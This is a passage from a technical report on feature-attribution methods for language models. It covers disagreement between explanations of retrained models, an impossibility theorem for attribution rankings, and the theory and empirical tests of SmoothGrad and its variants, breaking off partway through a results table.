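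Some of the agreement between trained models may therefore come from their shared encoder rather than from what they learned about film reviews or headlines. An overlap of 0.68 could overstate how consistently the vanilla gradient explains the models' decisions.

Zafar and colleagues also found that removing tokens in the order given by an attribution usually changed an untrained model's prediction sooner than removing them in random order. For BERT on film-review sentences, the prediction changed after 42% of the tokens were removed in vanilla-gradient order, compared with 49% in random order. So a good infidelity score doesn't show that an explanation reflects anything learned from the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes more broadly that several kinds of interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends treating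 explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty, and testing them against alternatives.

### Two hundred seeds

With only two models, it's hard to tell an occasional outlier from general disagreement. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French encoder with 110 million parameters, 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces (*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, 2024). The random seed set the starting weights of the added layers, the order of the training articles and the units that dropout switched off. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The researchers then selected groups of up to 100 models whose accuracies didn't differ significantly.

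The explanations come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the inputs, working backward layer by layer. LRP differs from a plain gradient because it replaces the ordinary derivative rules with its own rules for dividing the score. The version used here also uses attention weights and their gradients. It involves no random sampling, so reruns don't add to the variation.

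For two short news texts that all the compared models classified alike, the scores from the 100 most accurate models had average Pearson correlations of about 0.15 and 0.42. Among the 50 most accurate models, these rose only to 0.18 and 0.47. Seeds 1 and 2 gave similar maps that emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while seed 3 emphasised the political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union", so a reader would draw quite different conclusions about what makes the text look like news.

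Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert followed up by looking at which tasks produce such disagreement (*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, 2026). They again trained 200 models per task, using RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French, and explained them with LRP. In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words, and the class depended only on whether the sentence contained "John" or "James". All the selected models were 100% accurate, and their explanations agreed almost perfectly. Shuffling the words lowered the agreement slightly.

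They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models were still perfectly accurate. Agreement stayed high for sentences with "John" but fell to about 0.7 for those without it. LRP scores only the words in the text, so it cannot highlight a missing name. Relevance was higher for words at the start and end of the sentence and near the replaced word.

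The 0.7 isn't directly comparable with Bogaert and colleagues' figures because Loncour and colleagues correlated each explanation with the average of all the others, and averaging removes much of the variation. If every pair among 100 models had a correlation of 0.5, each model would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the average of the other 99. On the same assumption, Bogaert and colleagues' 0.15 and 0.42 would become about 0.38 and 0.64.

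Loncour and colleagues also compared the news-or-opinion task with sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and number theory, where accuracy was 99.8%. Agreement differed significantly between the tasks. They attribute this to the more distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts, but the texts also differed in length and language, so vocabulary may not be the only cause.

None of the transformer studies repeated the pretraining. In the studies of BERT-like encoders, only the small added layers started from different weights. Repeating the pretraining could make a large difference, since *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that starting weights affected the stability of explanations more than any other source of randomness it tested. Scores could be more or less stable in current large language models, which cost too much to train for an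 experiment with 200 seeds to be practical.

### Redundant words

Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as one cause of the disagreement, since several words in a review may praise the film. Suppose training reviews that contain "witty" nearly always contain "charming" too. The data then provide clear evidence that the pair signals a positive review, but little evidence of how much credit each word deserves. Here are the logits that two invented models give to three texts, where a logit above zero means "positive".

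| Words in the text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "witty" and "charming" | 6 | 6 |
| only "witty" | 5 | 1 |
| only "charming" | 1 | 5 |

Both models classify all three texts as positive, and they give the same probability when both words are present. If the logit is a sum of one contribution per word, Gradient×Input on the logit gives "witty" 5 and "charming" 1 in model A, and the reverse in model B. Each attribution is correct for its model. For reviews that contain both words, any other split that adds up to 6 would fit equally well, so the starting weights and the order of the training data can determine which split a model learns.

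In the "John" task, only one word separates the classes, so models can't rely on different clues. A news article offers many, including quotation marks, dates, verbs such as "said" and the names of institutions. This fits the studies with 200 seeds, where agreement was nearly perfect when a single word decided the class and much lower for some news texts. But an imprecise method also has more chances to go wrong on a longer text, so these results don't prove that redundant clues cause the disagreement.

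A simpler model can avoid this variation. Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the share of adjectives and the presence of quotation marks. Its training always reached the same solution, so its explanations never changed, but its accuracy was only 88.9%. This stability comes from the training method and doesn't show that the model found the only correct set of clues.

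### What the impossibility theorem covers

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a theorem about this kind of disagreement. It defines three properties that a ranking of input features can have. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties.

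The theorem assumes that for some pair of features, j and k, one model scores j higher and another scores k higher. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say j. If it is also stable, it must put j first for every model, which makes it unfaithful to the model that scores k higher. The researchers checked the proof by computer. They also show that a broad class of randomised training methods produces such pairs when features are correlated and play interchangeable roles in the data.

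In this theorem, "faithful" means agreeing with the attribution scores, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of this report. The theorem takes those scores as given, so it can't show whether they reflect what a model relied on. It allows a faithful and complete ranking for a single model, and the conflict arises only when one ranking has to cover several models. The same logic applies to ranking the tokens of one text, but there it establishes little more than that one ranking can't match two that disagree.

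To measure how often the conflict arises in practice, the researchers trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets and compared the importance of correlated features. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. Correlation alone wasn't enough to cause this. In a set of about 32,600 loans, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed. For text, this suggests that synonyms of similar importance are more likely to change order than words of very different importance that often occur together.

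Caraker and colleagues' only language-model test used attention scores, not gradients. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on film-review sentences with five seeds and compared how neighbouring tokens ranked. The order was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, including "not" and "bad", although the rankings of all tokens in a sentence had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96. Adding random noise to the attention weights instead of retraining made 88% of pairs unstable, but the noise changed the weights far more than fine-tuning did. They describe this as preliminary evidence and don't claim that it extends the theorem to transformers.

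### A faulty explanation or a different model

Attributions may disagree between seeds because the models themselves differ, rather than because the explanation method is at fault. Zafar and colleagues base their test on a principle from Sundararajan and colleagues that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions. Two classifiers that agree on 95% of labels don't meet this condition, and even where they choose the same class, their probabilities can respond differently to a changed word.

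The vanilla gradient satisfies the principle because two models that give the same output score at every point in embedding space have the same derivatives everywhere. If two models have different gradients at an input, their functions must therefore differ somewhere near it. The difference may be too small to matter, though, like the ripples in the sine example. LRP, however, can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function through different layers, because its rules depend on how a network arranges its calculation.

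Attributions may also differ because the models themselves differ. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model out of many equally good ones. It cites earlier work in which attributions for the same feature had opposite signs in models of nearly equal accuracy. Bogaert and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They suggest that the variation might resemble the different reasons human readers give for the same judgement, but also that scores for single tokens may be too simple to capture what the models do.

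Zafar and colleagues' results offer some support for the second reading. KernelSHAP had much lower infidelity than the vanilla gradient. On film-review sentences, it needed 22% of tokens to flip BERT's prediction, while the gradient needed 50%. If unfaithful scores were the main cause of disagreement, KernelSHAP should have agreed better between equivalent models. But its average overlap across all encoders and datasets was 0.65, slightly below the vanilla gradient's 0.68. The comparison is confounded because KernelSHAP's random sampling lowers its agreement and the shared encoder probably raises the gradient's.

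The sentences without "John" support the first reading. Every model could solve the task by detecting that the name was missing, yet their explanations differed, probably because there was no correct word for LRP to highlight. Some models might also have detected that the random replacement didn't fit the sentence, in which case part of the difference in explanations would reflect a real difference between the models.

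Deleting each model's top-ranked words and testing both models would help to separate the two readings. In the invented example, deleting "witty" lowers model A's logit by 5 and model B's by 1, while deleting "charming" lowers model A's by 1 and model B's by 5. Each model depends most on the word that its own attribution ranks first, so the attributions reflect a real difference between the models. If deleting "witty" lowered both logits by 5 and deleting "charming" lowered both by 1, model B's attribution would be wrong. None of the retraining studies described here made this comparison. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens only in the order given by each model's own attributions.

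A researcher would need to remove words both one at a time and in combination. If either "witty" or "charming" is enough to make both models confident, deleting only one has little effect, and the researcher can't tell which word each model relies on more. For SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP, the researcher could rerun the method on each unchanged model to measure how much of the disagreement is sampling error.

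Tasks decided by a single word offer another test of attribution methods, because every accurate model has to rely on that word. LRP passes this test in Loncour and colleagues' "John" experiment. Repeating the experiment with the vanilla gradient, Gradient×Input and SmoothGrad would show how much their scores vary between models that rely on the same word.

If the disagreement is real, its importance depends on what the explanation is for. A developer debugging a deployed classifier needs to know what that classifier relies on, even if a retrained copy would rely on something else. A linguist can't determine from one model which words distinguish opinion from news. Bogaert and colleagues raise the harder case of an automated legal judgment. If equally accurate models reach the same verdict for different reasons, giving the defendant only one of those reasons is partly arbitrary, even if it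 faithfully describes the model the court used.

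## How SmoothGrad works and what it can and cannot remove

If a gradient fluctuates over tiny distances, its average over a small neighbourhood should be steadier than its value at a single point. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to image classifiers by averaging the gradients computed on many noisy copies of a photograph.

The SmoothGrad researchers mainly tested Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In one experiment, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a noisier version that people can't tell apart from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. They took this as support for the conjecture that fluctuating gradients cause grainy attribution maps. They then inspected the maps for 200 randomly chosen photographs and found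 that SmoothGrad picked out the object more cleanly than the vanilla gradient or Integrated Gradients (IG).

This is evidence that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, and that noise might sharpen the maps for another reason, such as affecting some textures more than others.

### The procedure for text

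Tokens have no brightness to disturb, so the noise goes into their embeddings.

1. Look up the embeddings and choose an output score S, such as the logit of the target word.
2. For every entry of every embedding, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it.
3. Run the model on the noisy embeddings and compute the gradient of S for each token.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise until there are n gradients per token.
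5. Average each token's n gradients, then reduce the average to one number with the L2 norm or with a dot product with the original embedding.

For token i, with εₖ as the noise in copy k, the average is

ĝᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∇ᵢS(x + εₖ).

The target word has to stay the same throughout, even if the model would predict a different word for some of the noisy copies.

The order of operations in step 5 matters. If two copies give a one-number embedding gradients of 1 and −1, the average is 0 and so is its norm. Taking the norms first gives 1 and 1, which average to 1. Multiplying each gradient by its own noisy embedding instead of the original adds, on average, σ² times the sum of the token's second derivatives, which brings curvature back into the score.

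*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that provides SmoothGrad for language models from early BERT variants to Llama 3.1. By default, the library computes attributions for logits and multiplies gradients by the input, so its SmoothGrad scores are a smoothed form of Gradient×Input.

### The gradient of a blurred model

Let S_σ(x), a blurred version of the model's output, be the average of S(x + ε) over all possible noise ε of scale σ. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of S_σ. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, prove that the estimate has no systematic error and approaches the exact value as the sample count n grows. The choice of σ determines which blurred function the method explains.

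Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) show in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that, with unlimited samples, SmoothGrad gives the slopes of the linear function that best fits the model's outputs on the noisy copies of the input. It therefore describes the trend across a neighbourhood of the input rather than at a single point, as the vanilla gradient does.

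The blurred gradient cannot change arbitrarily fast. Suppose the gradient g of the original model never has a norm above L. If the input moves in a direction u of length 1, the blurred gradient changes at the rate

E[g(x + ε)(u · ε)] / σ²,

where E is the average over the noise. The number u · ε has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so its average size is σ√(2/π). The rate is therefore at most L√(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8L/σ. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derives the constant √(2/π) in the same way for a function bounded by 1 and σ = 1. Agarwal and colleagues give a smaller limit, L/(2σ), but their proof drops a factor of 2. The function L|x| is a counterexample, since its blurred slope changes at a rate of 0.8L/σ at x = 0.

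The bound needs no limit on curvature, so it holds even at the kink of a ReLU. However, two gradients of norm at most L cannot differ by more than 2L, so the bound adds information only for moves shorter than about 2.5σ, which is very short for text. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise on one token is about 64σ long. If the noise is a tenth as long as the embedding, σ is 1/640 of the embedding's length, and the bound is informative only for moves of up to 0.4% of that length. Two words with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 45% of that length apart, and for the bound to be informative over that distance, the noise would have to be about 11 times as long as the embedding.

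Smoothing may still help with synonyms in practice, because the bound describes the worst case. But the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Remaining ripple and sampling error

Blurring a wave sin(kx) multiplies its height by e^(−k²σ²/2). In the earlier example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x), the slope swings by ±1 around an average of 1. With σ = 0.02, the factor is e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so blurring reduces the swing to about ±0.14 around the same average. A slower wave, sin(10x), keeps 98% of its height. SmoothGrad thus removes variation over distances that are short compared with σ and leaves broader bends almost unchanged.

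These are exact averages, which a finite number of samples can only approximate. The slope at each noisy copy can still be anywhere between 0 and 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the average of n copies has a standard error of about 0.7/√n. With 10 copies, the number Zafar and colleagues used, the standard error is 0.22, which is larger than the remaining ripple. Reducing it to 0.135 takes about 27 copies.

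The score S = f(x₁) + x₂ shows how this affects a ranking. At x₁ = 0, the first token's blurred slope is 1.14 and the second's is exactly 1, so the first token should rank higher. The table gives approximate results for runs with different noise.

| Copies | Standard error | Runs with the first token on top | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 73% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 92% | 15% |
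| 100 | 0.07 | 97% | 5% |

At the original input, the vanilla gradient ranks the first token highest on every run. SmoothGrad makes the scores in this example less sensitive to small input changes, but its random sampling can change the ranking between runs. Even the exact blurred gradient, which has no sampling error, doesn't stabilize the ranking, because at x₁ = 0.031 the first token's slope is 0.86 and the order reverses, as it did without smoothing. The gap between the scores is much smaller, though, which is reasonable because the two tokens matter equally over any distance much longer than a ripple.

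Sampling error also biases the L2 norm upward. If V is the total variance of a token's gradient across noisy copies, averaging n copies gives a squared norm that exceeds its exact value by V/n on average. A token with an exact norm of 1 and V = 10 would score about 1.41 with 10 copies, enough to overtake a token with a steady gradient of norm 1.2, but only about 1.05 with 100 copies. A small n therefore favours tokens with erratic gradients, whose influence smoothing is meant to reduce.

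The number of copies needed depends on the model. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50, but a heatmap can look stable while tokens with similar scores still swap ranks. Agarwal and colleagues compared explanations for neighbouring inputs, using small networks trained on company finances and online shopping. With SmoothGrad, the differences between explanations levelled off near zero at about 200 copies. Those networks had at most 15 input features, whereas BERT-base represents a 20-token sentence with 15,360 embedding values. According to Poché and colleagues, a gradient-based attribution usually takes 5 to 20 gradient computations. In the sine example, the standard error would be 0.31 with 5 computations and 0.16 with 20.

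### Flat regions

SmoothGrad can deal with saturation only if the noise moves some copies of the input out of the flat region. The earlier function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat above x = 1, so its smoothed slope at x = 2 equals the probability that the noise moves the input below 1. This is about 0.0000003 for σ = 0.2, 0.023 for σ = 0.5 and 0.16 for σ = 1, compared with IG's average slope of 0.5.

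The estimate also varies widely between runs, because few noisy copies land outside the flat region. With σ = 0.5 and 10 copies, all the copies stay inside it in about 79% of runs, and the estimate is exactly zero. In the other runs, the estimate is 0.1 or more, at least four times the correct blurred slope.

The problem is worse with thousands of dimensions, because the noise spreads over all of them. In the 4,096-dimensional example, noise a tenth as long as the embedding typically moves the input by only 0.16% of the embedding's length in any given direction. If the model leaves its flat region only when a word's embedding shrinks by half, the noise will practically never reach that point, while IG moves straight toward it.

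Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced SmoothGrad, present it as a response to noisy gradients. They treat saturation as a separate problem and leave it to methods such as IG and layer-wise relevance propagation. Galinkin (2022), however, describes SmoothGrad as a response to both problems in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*.

### Differences between retrained models

SmoothGrad uses one set of weights, so it cannot average out differences between seeds. If the logits in the invented example with "witty" and "charming" are linear functions of the embeddings, smoothing leaves their gradients unchanged, and the two models' smoothed attributions disagree exactly as much as the unsmoothed ones.

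Smoothing would help if two models followed the same broad trend and differed only in small local fluctuations. Zafar and colleagues' results give little sign of this, since SmoothGrad barely changed the average overlap between retrained classifiers.

Zhou and colleagues describe two related methods: NoiseGrad, which multiplies the model's weights by random numbers centred on 1 and averages the resulting gradients, and FusionGrad, which also adds noise to the input. Both average over slightly altered copies of one trained model. A retrained model may have learned to rely on different words, and small random changes to the first model's weights need not produce a similar model.

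### Choosing the noise scale

Smilkov and colleagues set σ as a percentage of the range between an image's lowest and highest values. Levels of 10% to 20% generally looked best to them, although the ideal level varied from image to image. The same rule gives strong noise for text. If the 4,096 entries of an embedding follow a normal distribution, the lowest and highest are about seven standard deviations apart. Noise at 10% of that range is about 0.7 times as long as the embedding, and noise at 20% is about 1.4 times as long. A value of σ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of the embedding's entries.

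The noise SmoothGrad adds can move an embedding further than many word swaps would, but almost never towards another word. Embeddings have so many dimensions that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line between any two words. A noisy copy of "film" therefore stays closer to "film" than to "movie", even when it is far from both. So SmoothGrad averages gradients at points that correspond to no word, rather than at synonyms.

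This problem is milder for images than for text, where practically every noisy copy is an invalid input. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that SmoothGrad pushes some pixel values outside their valid range, and puts the resulting proportion of noise in the maps at up to 12.6%.

With too little noise, SmoothGrad just returns the vanilla gradient at n times the computation. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, explain why using ReLU networks, which consist of linear pieces with a constant gradient in each. If all the noisy copies of the input land in the same piece, averaging changes nothing. The copies need to reach many pieces but stay close enough to the input to be relevant to it. A transformer with smooth activations has no such pieces, but the noise must still cover the distance over which the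 gradient fluctuates. In the sine example, σ = 0.005 leaves 88% of the gradient's swing.

Between these extremes, the choice of σ can change which token ranks first. Suppose one token contributes 0.01 sin(100x) to the output, evaluated at x = 0, and another has a constant slope of 0.5. The first token's smoothed slope is 0.61 at σ = 0.01 and 0.14 at σ = 0.02, so doubling the noise reverses the order. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) explain in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that taking a gradient amplifies fine ripples and adding noise suppresses them, so each σ emphasises a particular band of frequencies. Among waves sin(kx) of equal height, the one with k = 1/σ affects the smoothed gradient most. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that people are tempted to adjust the settings until an explanation looks the way they think it should, which would make it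 more plausible but not more faithful.

It is safer to fix σ in advance and report the ranking at several values. Recording the model's output on each noisy copy is also worthwhile, since the forward pass computes it anyway. If the average probability of the target word drops from 0.9 to 0.2, most of the gradients come from inputs on which the model would probably have written something else.

### Squared gradients and variances

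Two variants of SmoothGrad use the same noisy copies but combine their gradients differently. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) defines SmoothGrad-Squared as the average of the squared gradients and VarGrad as the variance of the gradients. For text, summing either quantity over a token's embedding entries gives one score per token. The average of a squared quantity is its squared average plus its variance, so a token's SmoothGrad-Squared score equals the squared norm of its SmoothGrad gradient plus its VarGrad score.

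The score S = f(x₁) + x₂ shows how much the choice matters. These are exact averages for σ = 0.02.

| Method | First token, x₁ = 0 | First token, x₁ = 0.031 | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.14 | 0.86 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 1.77 | 1.23 | 1 |
| VarGrad | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

Both variants rank the first token highest at both points, so their rankings are stable, but they do this by giving the first token credit for its ripple. VarGrad gives the second token a score of zero because that token's gradient never varies, even though the token matters just as much as the first. In an exactly linear model, VarGrad would give every token a score of zero.

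The spectral analysis by Mehrpanah and colleagues treats SmoothGrad-Squared as another filter that removes fine ripples as σ grows. The sine example contradicts this. As σ grows, the average squared slope settles at 1.5, and the ripple still accounts for 0.5 of it because squaring prevents positive and negative fluctuations from cancelling.

Hooker and colleagues nevertheless found that both variants worked far better than plain SmoothGrad on images. They removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. Without retraining, accuracy could fall because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network, not because they had lost useful information. Removing the pixels chosen by plain SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies, lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Removing those chosen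 by either variant lowered it much more, across three datasets.

They don't settle why the variants succeed, but they note that the average gradient is often much smaller than its fluctuations. Averaging only 15 copies may then be too few for plain SmoothGrad, and its scores could be mostly sampling error. The variants might also succeed because fluctuating gradients mark the objects in a photograph, for instance at their edges. Neither explanation would necessarily apply to words.

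### Whether the blurred model is the model of interest

Even with unlimited samples, SmoothGrad explains S_σ rather than S, the model that produced the answer. In their work on rounding off the corner of the ReLU, Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the two models' gradients, summed over the data. The vanilla gradient has a gap of zero because it involves no second model.

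They estimate the gap indirectly, from how much a method reduces the graininess of the attribution map. SmoothGrad reduced it by about 27% for a small convolutional ReLU network, from 0.390 to 0.286 on their scale. The reduction was about 6% for ResNet-50 and less than 1% for a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image. Their comparison of activation functions suggests that the vision transformer's small reduction was due more to its architecture than to its smooth activations.

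The small figure for the transformer is encouraging but weak evidence about language models. The measure and the theory behind it apply to neighbouring pixels, not to the entries of an embedding. The measure also ignores position, so it could show no change when a map's highlight moves from one object to another. Even with a gap of zero, the vanilla gradient might not be faithful in the sense used here, because it can still miss important tokens in flat regions.

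A good argument for the blurred model is that its slope can better predict the effect of a finite change. At x = 0, the vanilla slope of the sine function is 2, but increasing x by 1 raises the output by only about 1, which is much closer to the blurred slope of 1.14. Text edits are never infinitesimal, so readers may have no use for the exact slope at a point.

The argument is weaker for text because it assumes that the noise resembles the changes a reader cares about. Someone who asks why a review was classified as positive wants to know what would happen if "superb" were removed or replaced with "decent". Random noise across thousands of embedding dimensions matches neither change. The fine structure of the gradient may also be part of how the model works. If a classifier responds sharply to a small shift in one word's embedding, an auditor would want to know, and a large σ could hide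 that sensitivity.

The objection does not apply to systems that use the blurred model to make their predictions. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* describes randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to each input many times and combines the network's predictions. If such a system averages class probabilities, SmoothGrad on those probabilities with the same σ estimates the gradient of the system's actual output. An ordinary language model runs once on the clean embeddings, so using SmoothGrad to explain it requires evidence that the blurred and original models depend on the same words.

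## Tests of SmoothGrad on language models

SmoothGrad made attributions much better in some tests on language models, but in one it did worse than a random ordering of the tokens. The favourable results come mostly from small models of 2019 to 2021, and the worst from models with 3 to 47 billion parameters. But the tests also differ in tasks, noise levels and the way they turn a gradient into a score, so model size may not explain the difference in results.

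### Word alignment in translation

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used attributions to find the source word behind each word of a translation. They scored every source word for every translated word, linked each translated word to its highest-scoring source word, and compared the links with those that human annotators had drawn. The standard measure for this is the alignment error rate:

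AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of links from the attribution, S is the set the annotators were sure of, and P is the set they accepted, which includes S. Suppose an attribution gives 10 links, of which 6 are in S and 2 more are only in P, and S has 8 links in total. The error rate is then 1 − (6 + 8)/18, or 22%.

The researchers trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer on 0.4 to 1.9 million sentence pairs per language pair, using preset designs meant for a small German-English dataset. SmoothGrad averaged the gradients from 30 noisy copies of each input, with σ = 0.15. The table gives error rates for German to English when the models had to produce the human translation.

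| Score | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5% | 42.8% | 53.4% |
| Attention weights, smoothed | 40.2% | 47.3% | 55.8% |
| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0% | 41.0% | 51.1% |
| Mean absolute gradient, smoothed | 40.7% | 39.4% | 36.4% |
| Gradient×Input | 33.1% | 47.5% | 77.7% |
| Gradient×Input, smoothed | 27.3% | 31.4% | 36.4% |

For the transformer, smoothing more than halved the error of Gradient×Input, from 77.7% to 36.4%. In the other five translation directions, the error fell from 69–78% to 26–43%. The researchers chose their settings on 30 of the 508 German-English test sentences, but the gains on French and Romanian can't come from that tuning.

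The improvement is large partly because the starting point was very poor. The same unsmoothed gradients gave an error of only 51.1% when the researchers averaged the absolute values of the gradient entries instead of taking the dot product with the embedding. After smoothing, both methods had an error of 36.4%, still worse than the 28.4% of fast-align, a dedicated alignment tool.

Smoothing the attention weights served as a control, because it adds the same noise to the input without involving gradients. It worsened the results for German to English in all three networks. For the transformer, it helped in three of the six directions and hurt in the other three, and it never helped nearly as much as smoothing Gradient×Input. Smoothing gradients didn't always help either. With the mean absolute gradient, it raised the convolutional network's error in five of the six directions.

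Ding and colleagues also varied the noise level, σ. In one German sentence, the transformer's unsmoothed score for "wir" was very low when the model wrote "we", but at σ = 0.15 "wir" scored highest. At σ = 0.05 the noise was too weak to add much new information, and at σ = 0.3 the links between source and output words were almost random. As the noise increased, the scores spread more evenly over the source words. Their average entropy, which is highest when all words score the same, was 1.91 without noise, 2.76 at σ = 0.15 and 2.85 at σ = 0.3. Because entropy rose only slightly between σ = 0.15 and σ = 0.3, it would have been little help in detecting that the noise had become too strong.

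The researchers take the results as a sign that a transformer's output is highly nonlinear almost everywhere, which makes the slope at a single point a poor guide to the wider trend. That would explain why the transformer gained so much more from smoothing than the convolutional network did. However, agreement with human alignments measures plausibility, since a model may translate a word correctly by relying on its neighbours. The researchers advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for attribution methods because the right links are often ambiguous, and suggest subject-verb agreement instead.

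### Number and gender agreement

Two years later, Ding and Koehn followed that suggestion. They trained three language models on Wikipedia articles: an LSTM with 162 million parameters, a QRNN (a cross between a convolutional and a recurrent network) with 154 million, and the 16-layer transformer with 247 million. They replaced each model's last layer with one that predicts only a tag, either singular or plural for the next verb, or masculine or feminine for the next pronoun. In the prefix "At the polling station people", the words "polling station" make "vote" more likely than "sing", but they aren't the reason the verb is plural. Predicting only the tag is meant to keep this effect on word choice out of the gradient.

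The plausibility test compares scores only among words that carry number or gender. An attribution passes if the highest-scoring of these words matches the predicted number or gender. For "The bride examined the son for injuries because", the top word should be "bride" if the model predicts a feminine pronoun and "son" if it predicts a masculine one. Random scores pass about half the time.

To test stability, they correlated the scores before and after swapping nouns, such as "nun" for "woman", in constructed sentences. They also correlated each model's scores with those of a shallower copy trained to imitate it. The transformer's copy had 4 layers. The attributions in the next table all use Gradient×Input, and SmoothGrad again averages over 30 noisy copies of the input. The correlations are for the grammatically expected tag, except in the constructed gender sentences, where either gender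 is possible and the feminine tag is used.

| Test on the 16-layer transformer | Unsmoothed | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, number, news (Penn Treebank) | 55% | 84% | 73% |
| Plausibility, number, constructed (Syneval) | 72% | 90% | 85% |
| Plausibility, gender, documents (CoNLL) | 67% | 96% | 83% |
| Plausibility, gender, constructed (Winobias) | 78% | 99% | 81% |
| Correlation after noun swap, Syneval | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
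| Correlation after noun swap, Winobias | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Correlation with imitation, Penn Treebank | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with imitation, Syneval | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with imitation, CoNLL | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with imitation, Winobias | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

SmoothGrad came first in every row. Scores based only on word position would also be stable, but always ranking the first noun highest would pass only about half of the constructed gender sentences. SmoothGrad passed nearly all of them, so position alone doesn't explain its stability.

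The imitation test is harder to interpret. The smaller transformer predicted text noticeably less well than the original, with a perplexity of 24.9 against 18.0 (lower is better), so the two models are not equivalent in the sense used in this report. There is probably some real difference in what they rely on, so it is unclear whether a correlation of 0.6 is too low, too high or about right for a faithful method.

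SmoothGrad did much worse on the recurrent networks. For the QRNN, the correlation with the imitation fell on all four datasets, for example from 0.21 to 0.04 on the Penn Treebank. The correlation after swapping nouns in the gender sentences fell from 0.57 to 0.18, and plausibility on the CoNLL documents fell from 67% to 50%.

SmoothGrad raised the LSTM's plausibility on every dataset, to 98% on the constructed gender sentences. But on those same sentences, the LSTM's attributions had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of its imitation, which had just one layer fewer. Plausibility can be high when the correlation is low because the plausibility test compares only a few nouns, while the correlation covers every word in the prefix. In one QRNN example, SmoothGrad ranked the two nouns correctly both before and after a swap, but the scores of the surrounding words changed.

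Ding and Koehn also tried the norm of the gradient instead of Gradient×Input. With the norm, SmoothGrad changed the transformer's plausibility little, from 60% to 59% on the Penn Treebank and from 48% to 44% on the constructed gender sentences. A norm has no sign, so it was likely to do badly on this test with or without smoothing. Ding and Koehn add that SmoothGrad had also not helped this kind of score in the 2019 translation experiments. That is broadly true of the convolutional network, but SmoothGrad lowered the transformer's error with the mean absolute gradient in all six translation directions.

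### Larger models

The results for larger models are much less encouraging. Achtibat and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with several other methods when they introduced AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. They measured faithfulness on LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) by setting every token's embedding to zero, then restoring the embeddings one by one and recording the model's output logit. If a method ranks the tokens well, the logit should rise early when the most important tokens are restored first and stay low for longer when they are restored last. The faithfulness score is the average logit with the most important tokens restored first minus the average with them restored last, so a random ranking scores about 0.

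The tests on Mixtral 8x7B (47 billion parameters) and Flan-T5-XL (3 billion) used reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly, and measured how often the highest-scoring token was part of the answer in the passage. This tests plausibility, since a model could also use other parts of the text.

| Method | LLaMA 2, next word on Wikipedia | LLaMA 2, film reviews | Mixtral, top token in answer | Flan-T5, top token in answer |
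|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.01 | 3% | 3% |
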